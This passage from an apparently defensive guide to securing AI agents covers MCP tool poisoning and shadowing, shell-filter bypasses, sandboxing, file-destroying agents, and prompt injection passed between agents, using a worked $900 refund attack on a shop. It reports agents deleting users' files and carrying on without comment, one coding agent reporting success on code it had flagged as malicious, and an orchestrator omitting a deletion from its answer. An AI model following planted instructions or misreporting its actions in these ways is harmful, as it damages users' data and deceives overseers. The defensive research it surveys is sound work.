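| Remove the real tool and reuse its name | 94% | 18% |
| Register the name before the real tool does | 100% | 17% |
| Put instructions in a new tool's description | 59% | 81% |
| Hide the instructions in a very long description | 36% | 85% |
| Combine a false tool with instructions | 61% | 85% |

Better models offer little protection against a replaced tool, because the model is given only the false one. Attacks that took over a tool's name worked almost as well on these models as on older ones. The attacks usually broke the user's task, which might alert the user, but Lee and colleagues note that a more careful attacker could return a believable result and let the task continue. In a separate test, replacing a tool always worked if done before the agent started and never worked if done after the agent had listed the tools.

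Lee and colleagues then tried two defenses. One tied each tool name to the origin that registered it and rejected the same name from anywhere else. The other limited the data that third-party tools could receive. Each reduced the success rate of the attacks it targeted to 0%. Agents still called the malicious tools in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker.

These tests used a software substitute for Chrome's built-in WebMCP and simulated the origin check outside the browser. Building the check into a browser would be harder, because browsers normally run a third-party script with the same origin as the page that loaded it. The browser would therefore have to track which script registered each tool. A rule that favors the first registration would also protect an attacker who registered first.

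### Pinning, signing and scanning

The usual defense against a rug pull is pinning, which Invariant Labs recommended in 2025. When the user approves a tool, the client stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of its description and schema. The client compares this hash with each new listing and blocks the tool if anything has changed. Pinning would catch the poisoned June version of `track_parcel`, but not a description that was already poisoned in March. It also adds an approval prompt for every legitimate change to the description or schema, and it cannot detect a change in the server's code if both stay the same.

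Signing a tool's description lets the client check who published it. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes systems that verify these signatures and ask for approval again when a version changes. But a signature does not show that the publisher is honest or that the tool does what its description says.

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) tested a malicious tool that leaked data in all three trials despite signing and pinning. Adding confinement and information-flow labels did not stop the leak. The paper attributes this weakness to systems that label each call's output separately, assuming that a tool keeps nothing between calls. A tool can get around such labels by storing a secret during one call and releasing it in another.

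A client could also scan descriptions for hostile instructions. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner, which caught 20 of their 45 attacks. It missed those that used another language, sounded like company policy or arrived in a tool's result. It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, 6 of them because they mentioned another tool on the same server. *MCP-38* (2026) checked five commercial and open-source scanners and proxies against its list of 38 kinds of threat and found that together they covered at most 18.

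### Separate names and limited credentials

MCP does not require tool names to be unique across servers, and server names can also repeat. If the courier and the shop both offer a tool called `send_email`, the client has to tell the two apart. The specification recommends adding a prefix to each tool name, as in `courier.send_email`. The client should choose the prefix itself, because a malicious server could copy a trusted server's name.

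Prefixes stop one tool from taking another's place, but they don't stop shadowing, because the courier's description can still contain instructions for using `shop.send_email`. To prevent that, the shop could give the courier's tools to a separate agent that has no access to email or refunds. The shop's main agent would then never read the courier's descriptions, although it would still read that agent's reports.

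Limited credentials reduce the damage a bad server can do. The courier's token, for example, might let it read delivery addresses but not payment details. Limited credentials don't help against shadowing either, because shadowing uses the shop's own tools and credentials. Local servers are a bigger risk because, as Padilla notes, they run under the user's identity and can reach the user's files, so a token's scopes do not confine them.

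### Judging a tool by what it does

Pinning, signing and scanning deal with a tool's description, which may not match what the tool does. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, instead propose examining a tool's behavior before an agent may use it. Their system has four stages:

1. **Characterization.** ToolGuardian reads the tool's description, records its requests to the operating system, runs it in a test environment with imitation services, and analyzes its source code if available.
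2. **Fact generation.** It turns this evidence into short statements, for example that a tool uses the network although its description does not mention this.
3. **Policy evaluation.** A logic program applies written rules to these facts. One rule might reject any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network.
4. **Enforcement.** ToolGuardian admits, restricts or rejects the tool. Later it also checks each call against the current task, a form of per-call authorization.

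Ravindran and Deochake tested the system on eight benign tools and eight malicious variants of real ones. The malicious variants kept the original descriptions, so only their behavior could give them away. The table shows how the decisions changed as ToolGuardian gained more evidence:

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Benign tools rejected | Benign tools restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
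| Plus system requests | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Plus test runs | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Plus source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

ToolGuardian did no better than chance when it had only the tools' descriptions. It did best overall with test runs, getting 88% of decisions right and an F1 score of 0.86 (a measure that combines missed malicious tools with false rejections). With source code, it caught one more malicious tool but also rejected two legitimate ones because their code contained powerful functions.

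In the 88% figure, a restricted tool counts as admitted. At that level of evidence, ToolGuardian restricted all eight benign tools and the two malicious ones it had failed to reject, so its value would depend on how tight the restrictions are. Ordinary code and a language model also scored 0.86 when given the same facts, so the choice of policy language mattered less than the evidence.

ToolGuardian correctly judged all 20 test scenarios for calls made during a task. Some scenarios combined tools that are harmless on their own, such as one that reads a customer database and another that posts to an outside service. When the researchers removed the rules about combinations from the ordinary-code version, that version missed four unsafe workflows. But they had designed the rules and scenarios together, so the perfect score mainly shows that the rules work as intended.

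A tool can also behave safely during testing but misbehave later, for a certain customer or on a certain date. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar audit that runs a server in a container, sends it hostile inputs, and records the server's file and network activity. These inputs may trigger some hidden behavior, but no test can try every input.

Both methods work best when the shop can run the server itself. The courier's server runs on the courier's machines, so the shop can't record its system requests or read its code, and the courier can replace the program at any time. The shop can still limit what it sends. A parcel number is enough to track a delivery, so the shop doesn't need to send the courier's tool the customer's email or the price of the mug.

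## Running code and shell commands

The shop's own tools each do one narrow job. Suppose the manager also wants a weekly summary of refunds, and the developer gives the agent a shell tool called `run_command` to process the sales files. A shell is a program that takes typed commands and runs other programs. With this tool, the agent can do almost anything its user account can do. It could read the payment provider's key from a settings file and request a refund directly, bypassing the price check inside `issue_refund`.

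Schema validation can't separate safe commands from harmful ones, because the schema of `run_command` accepts any string. Permission to use the tool therefore covers reading a file, deleting it and sending it to a stranger. Of the 290 reports of file misuse in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 77 involved a harness that had rules for its own file tools but let shell commands reach the same files without applying those rules.

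A tool that runs model-written code causes similar trouble even if the code can call only approved tools. Microsoft Agent Framework has a feature called CodeAct, in which the model writes a short program that calls several tools, and the framework runs it as a single `execute_code` call. A five-step plan, for example, needs one such call instead of five model turns (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft says this can halve the delay and cut token use by more than 60% in tool-heavy work. But according to Microsoft's *CodeAct*, approval applies to the whole program, so a clerk who approves a program that refunds twenty customers approves all twenty amounts at once.

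CodeAct also bypasses FIDES, the framework's system for labeling untrusted data. Microsoft's *agent-framework-hyperlight* (2026), the notes for the package that runs these programs, warns that tool calls inside generated code skip the layer where FIDES does its checks. If a developer registers a tool that has FIDES settings, the package logs a warning and runs the code anyway. Microsoft advises developers to keep a tool as a direct tool if it has FIDES settings or if the user should see its side effects one by one, and both conditions apply to `issue_refund`.

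### Where the code runs

Running model-written code inside the framework's process is the least secure arrangement. The code shares memory with the dispatcher, so it may be able to read the API keys stored there or replace the function that checks refunds.

A subprocess is a separate program that the framework starts. It has its own memory, and the framework can stop it after a time limit and choose which environment variables (named settings that often include passwords) it receives. But it normally runs under the same user account, with access to the same files and network. The subprocess option in *adk-sandbox*, part of an independent Rust kit, enforces a time limit and isolates the environment variables but does not isolate memory or the network. A local executor in Google's TypeScript kit starts subprocesses with no restrictions. Google's *Class UnsafeLocalCodeExecutor* tells developers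 to use it only for trusted code.

A container gives the code its own view of files and processes, and can cut off its network access. But the container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw could let the code escape. Google offers an executor for production use on its Kubernetes service that uses gVisor, which puts an extra layer between the code and the kernel.

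WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that can affect the outside world only through functions the host supplies. The code starts with no access to files or the network, and the developer adds the access the job needs.

The frameworks' defaults differ a good deal:

| Product | Default or suggested starting point | Stronger option |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain shell tool | Directly on the host | Codex's sandbox or a Docker container |
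| AutoGen default executor | Docker if available, otherwise the host with a warning | Require Docker |
| Google ADK for Java, container executor | A container with network access and no resource limits | Strict mode |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | A local client, suggested for development | Docker or a hosted sandbox |
| Microsoft's Hyperlight package | A WebAssembly sandbox with a 30-second limit | |
| OpenAI's Codex | An operating-system sandbox with the network off | |

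LangChain's default is the riskiest of these. Supermodel's *ShellToolMiddleware Class*, which reproduces the LangChain source code, shows that the shell also inherits the parent program's environment variables unless the developer supplies others. LangChain recommends running on the host only in trusted settings or inside an existing sandbox, because commands can change anything the user account can reach. According to Microsoft's *autogen_ext.code_executors*, AutoGen's default depends on whether Docker is available, so the same program may run code in a container on a developer's laptop but directly on a server that lacks Docker.

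Even a container may restrict code very little. According to Google's *Class ContainerCodeExecutor*, the Java executor reuses one container for every run, so one customer's data could remain in it when the agent serves the next. An optional strict mode starts a fresh container each time, turns off the network, makes most of the filesystem read-only and limits memory and running time. Google plans to make strict mode the default in version 2.0 of the Java kit.

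OpenAI's *Sandbox clients* suggests the local client for quick development and a container or hosted service for stronger isolation. Codex is stricter by default. Its local sandbox typically limits commands to the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

Shared folders can undo much of this protection. The shell from Strands Agents can give the sandbox either a copy of a host folder or live access to it. If the developer doesn't specify which, the sandbox gets a copy when the folder is set up in a configuration file, but live access when it is set up in Python or Node.js code. Strands Agents warns developers to always specify the mode in code.

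### Why command filters fail

Many coding agents use a filter that blocks a shell command if its text matches a dangerous pattern. But the filter checks the text before the shell rewrites it. If a command contains `$HOME`, for example, the filter compares those five characters with its patterns, and the shell then replaces them with the path of the user's home folder. Shells make several kinds of substitution like this, so the command that runs may differ from the one the filter approved, and adding patterns doesn't fix the mismatch.

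The security company Adversa AI tested eleven popular open-source agents for this weakness. Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, published in June 2026, reports that ten of them left a way for a harmful command to reach the shell. They did so for quite different reasons:

| Design | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The filter compares raw text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Nearly all test commands got through, including 16 of 16 for opencode and 22 of 23 for Goose |
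| The filter first splits the command into words | Cline (optional filter), Roo-Code | 2 of 13 and 4 of 18 got through |
| No filter, and a person approves commands | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once approval is automatic |
| Commands run in a container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | The container protects the host, but local mode removes it |
| The filter follows the shell's rules more closely | Continue | 0 of 21 ran without permission |

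The headline figure of ten out of eleven is a slightly misleading measure of how well filters work, because only six of the agents had a filter. Five of those six failed. The two agents with containers were safe against these attacks in their default configuration.

An attack also requires the model to issue the harmful command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused direct requests to run a destructive command but often issued one when it appeared to be part of routine project work. Automatic execution must also be on, or the container must be off. Both settings are common in automated build systems, where nobody is present to approve commands. A malicious project can include a settings file that turns on automatic execution without the user choosing it, as Adversa AI found with Aider.

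Continue resisted attack because its filter first splits a command into the same words the shell would, then compares them. It also checks nested commands, and never gives the whole command more permissive treatment than the nested part. If the meaning depends on a substitution that the filter can't safely resolve, it asks a person. It always blocks a short list of destructive commands, whatever the user has allowed.

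This caution produces many unnecessary prompts, since harmless commands use `$HOME` too. Continue's command-line version has an automatic mode that skips these prompts. In that mode, 18 of Adversa AI's 24 live test commands ran or would have run, and the fixed list blocked the other six. Much of Continue's protection therefore comes from the person who answers its prompts.

Joshi recommends reading each command twice, once strictly to decide whether it may run without approval and once broadly to decide whether to refuse it. One reading cannot do both well, because automatic approval requires certainty about what the shell will do, while a refusal should cover anything that might be dangerous. Joshi also prefers a small grammar of approved commands to a list of forbidden ones, so that unfamiliar syntax triggers a request for approval. Crewroom does not yet meet this standard.

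Another solution is to avoid the ordinary shell. Datadog's *Agent Restricted Shell (rshell)* describes an interpreter that reads and runs commands itself, using its own restricted version of each permitted program. No second program can interpret the text differently, but the agent can use only the commands that Datadog has built.

A command filter would miss many attacks even if it interpreted every command perfectly. In Adversa AI's main example, the agent runs a project's ordinary test command, which looks harmless, but a project file that the command uses contains the harmful step. Although Adversa AI calls a filter like Continue's the only sound defense that stays on and runs inside the agent, this example shows why the operating system also has to limit what a command can do.

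### What a sandbox has to cover

A sandbox restricts the files and services that a command can reach, so it doesn't need to interpret the command, but developers still have to write its rules carefully. The per-command sandbox in Joshi's harness matches paths and operations, so it can block access to a path without protecting the file itself. If the rules let a command rename a protected file, the command can move the file to an unprotected path and read it there.

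Joshi therefore requires the sandbox to block creating, renaming and removing each protected path and every folder above it. The rule must also cover paths that don't exist yet, because a command could move a prepared folder into place later. Symbolic links, which are files that point to other paths, need similar care because if the sandbox follows one while building its list of allowed paths, it may add a protected file to that list. Joshi labels these three rules as reasoned, not fully tested.

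Login keys and cloud passwords are usually stored in known places, and Joshi recommends hiding those from every tool in every mode. This is harder for the many projects that keep passwords in a settings file their own tests need. Hiding the file breaks the tests, but leaving it readable exposes the passwords to an agent that has followed a hostile instruction. Joshi lets the developer decide whether to hide it. Passwords in environment variables are easier to protect, because the harness can remove them before it starts a command.

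The sandbox must also apply the same limits to every program that a command starts, because a build command may launch a compiler, a package installer and scripts from several third parties. Some of the harness's own tools run inside its main process, where a sandbox around shell commands has no effect. Crewroom has this gap, so its file tools don't reliably hide credentials. A command can also leave behind a startup script that runs later, outside the sandbox.

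If the network is open, hiding secrets is the only barrier to sending them out, so they can leak if that protection fails. It is much safer to turn the network off and let a proxy, a program that relays requests, allow only listed sites, but the list must then be kept up to date for software installation to work. Joshi considers the right default an open question. Some secrets can also be used without reading a file. A program that holds login keys may accept requests through a local socket (a connection point for other programs), so the sandbox has to block access to the socket as well.

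### Between checking a path and using it

A file tool might confirm that `reports/july.csv` is inside the shop's workspace and then open it. Between those two steps, another program could replace the `reports` folder with a link to a private folder. The tool would then open a file in the private folder, even though the path is the same and the check was correct when it ran. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

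Checking the path again just before opening it shortens the gap between the check and the opening but doesn't eliminate it. A safer method is to open the trusted folder first and keep it open, then open each part of the path relative to that folder, rejecting links. The operating system then checks and opens each part in one step. Microsoft's Hyperlight package uses this method to collect output files from subfolders, and doesn't return those files on systems that don't support it.

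### Files that agents have destroyed

Most of the damage reported in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* involved no attacker. The model chose a wrong action in 130 of the 290 reports, while prompt injection played a part in 21. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory, because the shell uses that character as shorthand for it. Another command erased an entire drive because its quotation marks were misplaced. A third agent damaged a settings file while installing an MCP server and then deleted the file, along with the user's access tokens. One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

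The paper examines the consequences in 207 of the reports, which describe confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Overwriting made up 44% of the cases, deletion 39% and leaked secrets 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

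These percentages show that a sandbox around the project folder would leave much of the problem unsolved, because the agent needs permission to change the files it might ruin. They don't measure how often agents destroy files, since the reports came mostly from public complaints and people rarely post about sessions where nothing went wrong.

### A filesystem that can undo the damage

The paper's proposed solution is YoloFS, a filesystem for Linux that sits between the agent's commands and the real files. It has three main parts:

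- **Staging.** When the agent changes, renames or deletes a file, only the agent's view changes. YoloFS stores the new contents separately and records which contents belong at each path. The real files stay as they were until the user accepts the changes, which the agent cannot do itself.
- **Snapshots.** After each command, YoloFS saves the current state and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to any earlier state. The steps it abandons stay in the record, so the user can still review them.
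- **Permission on access.** Nobody can undo the reading of a secret. When a program tries to open a file that no rule covers, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that file. If no answer comes in time, it refuses.

Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, can restore old versions. But it doesn't track files outside the project or files the user told it to ignore, and the agent can delete Git's history.

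In a test of YoloFS, Claude Code was given 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. It accepted the changes as normal in the other three, including one where a deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it. In those three, the real files were still intact, and the user could reject the changes.

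They also ran 112 routine file tasks to measure how often each agent interrupted the user:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

Codex did as well as YoloFS here by running commands in its sandbox first and asking for approval only when a command had to run outside it. In the 11 damaging tasks, though, Codex asked to run each command outside the sandbox, and its prompt did not show what the command would do.

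These results are promising, but the test conditions were easy. The projects in the damaging tasks had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file stood out. A real build may change hundreds of files, and both the agent and the user could overlook one deletion among them. The final review can also fail the same way the approvals did in Yan's study. Still, a user who reviews changes carelessly in YoloFS loses no more than one whose agent writes directly to the disk.

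### What isolation costs

Isolation usually adds little delay. Joshi measured a sandbox delay of tens of milliseconds per command, while a model turn often takes seconds. YoloFS read and wrote files within 2% of the speed of a standard Linux filesystem. In a test based on real programming work, it needed an extra 3.5 seconds to save more than 100,000 files at the end. Containers can take longer to start, so Google keeps some ready.

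Setup can be a bigger obstacle. YoloFS supports only two versions of the Linux kernel. Microsoft's Python package for Hyperlight currently installs its sandbox only on certain Linux and Windows machines. The host must also support hardware virtualization, according to *超光CodeAct*, the Chinese edition of Microsoft's Hyperlight guide. Code in Hyperlight's sandbox can't use Python libraries installed on the host, which could rule out many data-analysis tasks.

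Of the problems a sandbox can cause, blocking legitimate work does the most harm to security, because it gives users a reason to turn the sandbox off. Sandboxes in the misuse reports blocked test suites, software builds and access to graphics processors. When a sandbox blocks a command, many harnesses offer to run it again without the sandbox, and after enough of these prompts users tend to disable the sandbox altogether. A slightly looser sandbox may therefore protect users better than a strict one, because they are more likely to leave it on.

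These drawbacks are easily worth accepting for a coding agent that runs strangers' code, since without these protections that code could reach every file and password on the account. The shop's agent can avoid most of the drawbacks because its weekly summary needs only a fixed function that adds up refunds. The developer could write that function and remove the shell tool.

### Misuse of a permitted service

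Suppose the shop keeps a code tool in a WebAssembly sandbox with no files and no network, and lets the code call `issue_refund`. When the hostile email arrives, the model writes a program that requests a $900 refund. The refund goes through even though the sandbox works as designed, because `issue_refund` runs outside the sandbox.

Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, warn about agents that can issue refunds, change databases and run code. They argue that defenses at a system's edge do not show how such an agent behaves inside it. Microsoft notes that a sandbox's list of permitted sites does not restrict which host functions code in the sandbox can call, and tells developers to keep credentials and access checks inside those functions. For the shop, that means storing the payment key where only `issue_refund` can read it and keeping the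 price check inside that function.

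## Passing work between agents

The shop could try to keep hostile emails from triggering refunds by splitting the support agent into a reader agent, which opens emails but has no tool that spends money, and a payment agent, which can call `issue_refund` but never opens emails. But the payment agent still needs the refund details, and the text it receives from the reader may include the paragraph about $900.

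### Who chooses the next agent

Frameworks differ in who decides which agent works next and in how much text they pass along with the task. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes how LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI define routes between agents. The OpenAI Agents SDK and LlamaIndex use two other designs.

| Framework | Who chooses the next agent | What the next agent receives |
|---|---|---|
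| LangGraph | The developer, through edges in code, some of which may depend on a model's output | The shared state |
| AutoGen group chat | A model, or a fixed rotation | The shared conversation |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The current agent's model, through a tool call | The whole conversation, unless the developer filters it |
| CrewAI | The order of the tasks, or a manager agent | The results of earlier tasks |
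| LlamaIndex Workflows | The type of event that the last step returned | The contents of that event |

In all five designs, the agent that receives a task uses its own tools and credentials, regardless of who sent the task. A reader agent that cannot issue a refund can therefore cause one by passing a request to an agent that can.

According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the company's SDK presents a handoff to the model as a tool, with a name such as `transfer_to_refund_agent`, and by default the new agent receives the entire previous conversation. The shop's payment agent would therefore receive the full hostile email, so splitting the agent would achieve very little. Developers can filter the history, and the SDK includes a filter that removes tool calls. That should remove the email, but the reader's summary of it would stay. The SDK's input guardrails don't help either, because they run only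 on the first agent in the chain.

OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends a handoff when a specialist agent should take over the next response. Otherwise, a manager agent can call the specialist as a tool and stay responsible for the reply. The specialist then receives only the input written for it, so a tool call is safer for refunds.

LangGraph's fixed edges can stop a reader agent's model from choosing a payment agent as the next step, but they don't control what the reader agent writes into the shared state.

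### How a summary becomes a payment

Here is how the $900 refund gets through when the reader passes on only a summary:

1. The reader agent opens the hostile email. It has no refund tool, so it cannot do what the paragraph asks.
2. Its model writes a summary: "Order 4417, mug arrived broken. The new policy sets the refund at $900."
3. The framework gives this summary to the payment agent as its task, in the same role as an instruction from the shop.
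4. The payment agent's model reads what looks like a request from a colleague and calls `issue_refund` with 900.

Neither agent exceeded its permissions. An accurate summary of the email was enough to pass the attack on, even if the reader's model did not follow the email's instructions. Any delimiters around the email were lost when the reader rewrote the text. A filter on incoming mail can catch the attack only when the email arrives, because it does not inspect messages between agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) found that attacks sent through such messages succeeded 31% of the time.

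Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and showed that it can defeat agents that each run CaMeL. They asked a system of three such agents to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing some job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The first two agents kept to their plans because their planning models never received the database text. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the request as trusted and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

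The paper also proves a general version of this result. Suppose a system has at least two agents, one of which has a tool that returns untrusted data, and any agent can pass one tool's result to another tool or agent. Then, for at least one user request, outside text can add new actions, even if every agent is secure on its own.

### Measured attacks

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) published some of the first measurements in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. They tested the open-source frameworks AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT close to their default settings. In each test, the user asked the system to open a file or web page that contained a fake error message saying that the system had to run a file to view it. The agent that read this message reported the "error", and the system then sent the file to an agent that could run code.

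The table shows how often the web version of the attack reached the point where the system would have run the attacker's program. The researchers replaced that last step with a harmless marker, so the rates count attempted executions.

| Setup | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, model selects the speaker | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
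| AutoGen, fixed rotation | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | | |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper's main results, averaged across models, range from 45% to 64%. Most of these averages are lower than the mean of the per-model figures, which are more reliable.

AutoGen's fixed rotation was no better at stopping the attack than letting a model choose the speaker, probably because each agent could still read part of what the others had written. The attack also bypassed the models' own safeguards. When a user asked GPT-4o directly for the same kind of program, it refused 72% of the time and never ran the program. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent identified the program as malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. Older prompt injection texts almost never worked on these systems, so testing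 with only those texts would have made the systems look safe.

Later work showed that access control does not remove the problem. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a system in which only privileged users could reach a table of social security numbers. The attacker planted text in a public table and waited for a privileged user to ask an ordinary question. The database agent then fetched the private numbers with that user's permissions, and the orchestrator had a notification agent email them to the attacker. Four of the five models tested were vulnerable to at least one version of the attack, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted them all. An attack counted as successful only if the right data reached the attacker's address.

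Newer models resist known attacks much better, as GPT-5.5 did in the AgentDojo tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. But those tests didn't include the false error message, so they don't show whether it still works.

Adding a second agent to check the first can make things worse. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked for advice from a local page that contained a planted instruction to delete a file. One agent read the page and deleted the file. A second agent, assigned to verify the work, opened the same page, confirmed the summary and ran the same deletion command. The orchestrator accepted both replies, and its final answer did not mention the deletion. This is one case with MiniMax models, but any checker that reads the hostile text is exposed to the same attack.

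### Passing on less authority

One remedy is to reduce permissions each time an agent delegates work. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, describe a runtime that applies this rule to every new task:

```
scope(child task) ⊆ grant(child agent) ∩ scope(parent task)
```

The child task gets only the permissions that the administrator granted to its agent and that the parent task also had. If the shop's reader agent sends a task to the payment agent, that task can't issue refunds, because the reader had no refund permission. This rule blocks the $900 refund, but also the legitimate $30 one.

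To allow legitimate refunds, a coordinator with refund permission has to start both tasks. The payment task can then issue a refund of any size again, because permissions in this runtime specify a kind of action and a target but not an amount, so the shop still needs the price check inside `issue_refund`. Reducing a task's authority is more useful for removing permissions it never needs, such as access to a shell tool or other customers' records.

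### Passing on records instead of text

The shop can also replace the reader's summary with a record that has fixed fields:

```
{"order": 4417, "damaged": true}
```

The record has no field for an amount or a policy, so the payment step must take the price from the order database. A hostile email can still change the order number or falsely claim damage, as it could with CaMeL. Adding a free-text "notes" field would remove most of the protection.

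Developers using OpenAI's SDK can require a handoff to include typed data, such as the reason for escalating a complaint. The next agent also receives the conversation history unless a filter removes it.

Some tasks do need text, such as forwarding a customer's complaint. For these, Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which gives each request between agents two separate parts:

```
payment_agent(
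    message="Refund this order and send the customer the reply.",
    variables={"order": order, "reply": draft})
```

The receiving agent's planning model reads only the message, never the contents of the variables, though its program can use them. The interpreter rejects any request whose message depends on any tool's output, and each variable keeps its record of where the data came from.

In tests, Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack, including the few that had succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately. It lowered completion of professional tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. This further drop is small for a system that already uses CaMeL, but CaMeL itself lowers completion much more.

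The guarantee covers only systems in which each agent has one parent and agents communicate only through calls and replies. It doesn't cover group chats or agents that share a memory. The current interpreter can also miss an indirect dependency, for example when untrusted data decides which of two trusted values the program uses.

### Agents run by other organizations

The courier might offer the shop an agent instead of a tool, so the two sides can arrange a new delivery date over several messages. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced and the Linux Foundation now governs, standardizes such exchanges. Each agent publishes a card with its address, its skills and the login methods it accepts. Other agents then send it tasks, which may run for minutes or hours.

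The card is an obvious target. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes fake cards that copy a trusted one and change only the address, and cards whose descriptions contain instructions for the model that reads them. Version 1.0 specifies how to sign a card and check the signature, but the shop's client has to perform that check.

| What the shop may want to know | Does A2A settle it? |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the courier's card? | Yes, if the courier signed it and the shop checks the signature |
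| Does the organization behind the signing key deserve trust? | No, the shop has to decide |
| Who is sending this request? | The receiving server must authenticate every request |
| May the caller see or cancel this task? | The server must check on every operation |
| Does the agent do what its card describes? | No, skills are only names, tags and examples |
| Is the text of a message safe to act on? | No |

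The protocol also does not cover how to obtain login credentials, as Google noted in an early version of the specification. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity tools for agents, explains that the server must check access before any lookup that could reveal whether a task exists. An outsider therefore cannot find other customers' tasks by guessing their identifiers.

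A2A also lets an agent pause a task when it needs a credential or a person's approval. Ghumare stresses that pausing does not itself authorize anything, and that a credential obtained during one pause does not automatically cover later messages. Credentials should be sent over a separate channel. Otherwise, every agent in a chain of requests could read them.

These rules protect the shop from impostors, but not from an honest courier whose agent repeats hostile text. If a customer writes false instructions in a delivery note and the courier's agent includes them in its reply, the shop receives an authenticated message that contains the attack. The shop should treat that reply as untrusted and restrict what its own agents can do after reading it.

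### Checking the routes before a run

When a developer fixes the routes in code, a program can examine all of them before any agent starts. Agentproof does this by extracting a graph from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google's Agent Development Kit. It then checks six properties:

- The run can reach every exit.
- Every step the run can reach leads to some exit.
- No step except an exit is a dead end.
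- Every edge out of a routing step has a condition.
- The graph contains a human approval step. In a stricter version, every path to a sensitive tool passes through one.
- Every tool step names its tools.

The stricter approval check matters most for the shop. Agentproof removes all human steps from the graph, then searches from the start. If it can still reach `issue_refund`, some path bypasses the manager, and Agentproof prints that path. This would catch a shortcut that a developer added for regular customers and forgot about, even if no test had used it.

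Agentproof can also check rules about order, such as "after drafting an email, a human review must follow". It turns each rule into a small state machine that tracks how much of the rule a run has satisfied, then searches every reachable combination of graph step and machine state. The rule language cannot refer to the past, so it cannot require that an approval came before a refund. Its sample rule for software deployment only requires approval afterward. Developers who need approval first can use the path check.

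Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate defects. Agentproof found all the planted structural defects, which were in five workflows. It also reported that ten workflows had no human approval step, although some of these arguably did not need one. Checking the structure of a graph with 5,000 steps took only about a tenth of a second. The tests show that the checks work, but they do not measure how common such defects are in real products.

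In LangGraph, Agentproof identifies an approval step by checking for "human" in its name. It would miss a real approval step called `manager_check`, and it might accept one called `human_review` even if a model does the review.

These checks are much less useful when a model chooses the route. If the model can pick any agent as the next speaker, the graph needs an edge from every agent to every other one. Agentproof treats every edge as one that a run could follow, so it will find a path from the reader to the payment agent that avoids the manager. It cannot determine whether the model would ever choose that path. A developer can still get a useful guarantee by setting the edges around `issue_refund` in advance and letting the model choose only among harmless steps. The guarantee no longer holds if the program adds agents or routes during a run.

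Even a perfect graph of approved paths does not check the text sent along them. The hostile summary can still reach the manager, who then has to notice the $900.

### Finding every agent that read a bad output

If the reader agent misreads a price list, the payment agent, a stock agent and a reporting agent may all use the result before anyone notices. Stopping the reader then does not stop the other three. Airlock, the system by Zhan and colleagues, is designed to find the agents that used the faulty result.

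A program on each machine relays the agents' messages and actions and records what each agent read. When an alert marks an output as bad, Airlock uses these records to find every agent that relied on it, directly or through another agent's work. It can then pause all the affected agents and hold their pending actions (full quarantine), or block only enough to keep the bad data from reaching protected actions such as payments (the optimized cut). For the optimized cut, Airlock looks for the set of blocks that disrupts the least healthy work, considering only blocks that can take effect before the protected action happens. It starts with temporary blocks and lifts the unnecessary ones only after every machine has confirmed the change.

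The researchers compared several responses in 54 runs of multi-agent workflows with planted faults:

| Response to the alert | Runs with no bad protected action afterward | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty output | 3 of 54 | 100% |
| Cut the faulty agent's future connections | 12 of 54 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 of 54 | 99% |
| Stop every task downstream | 54 of 54 | 38% |
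| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 of 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 54 of 54 | 100% |

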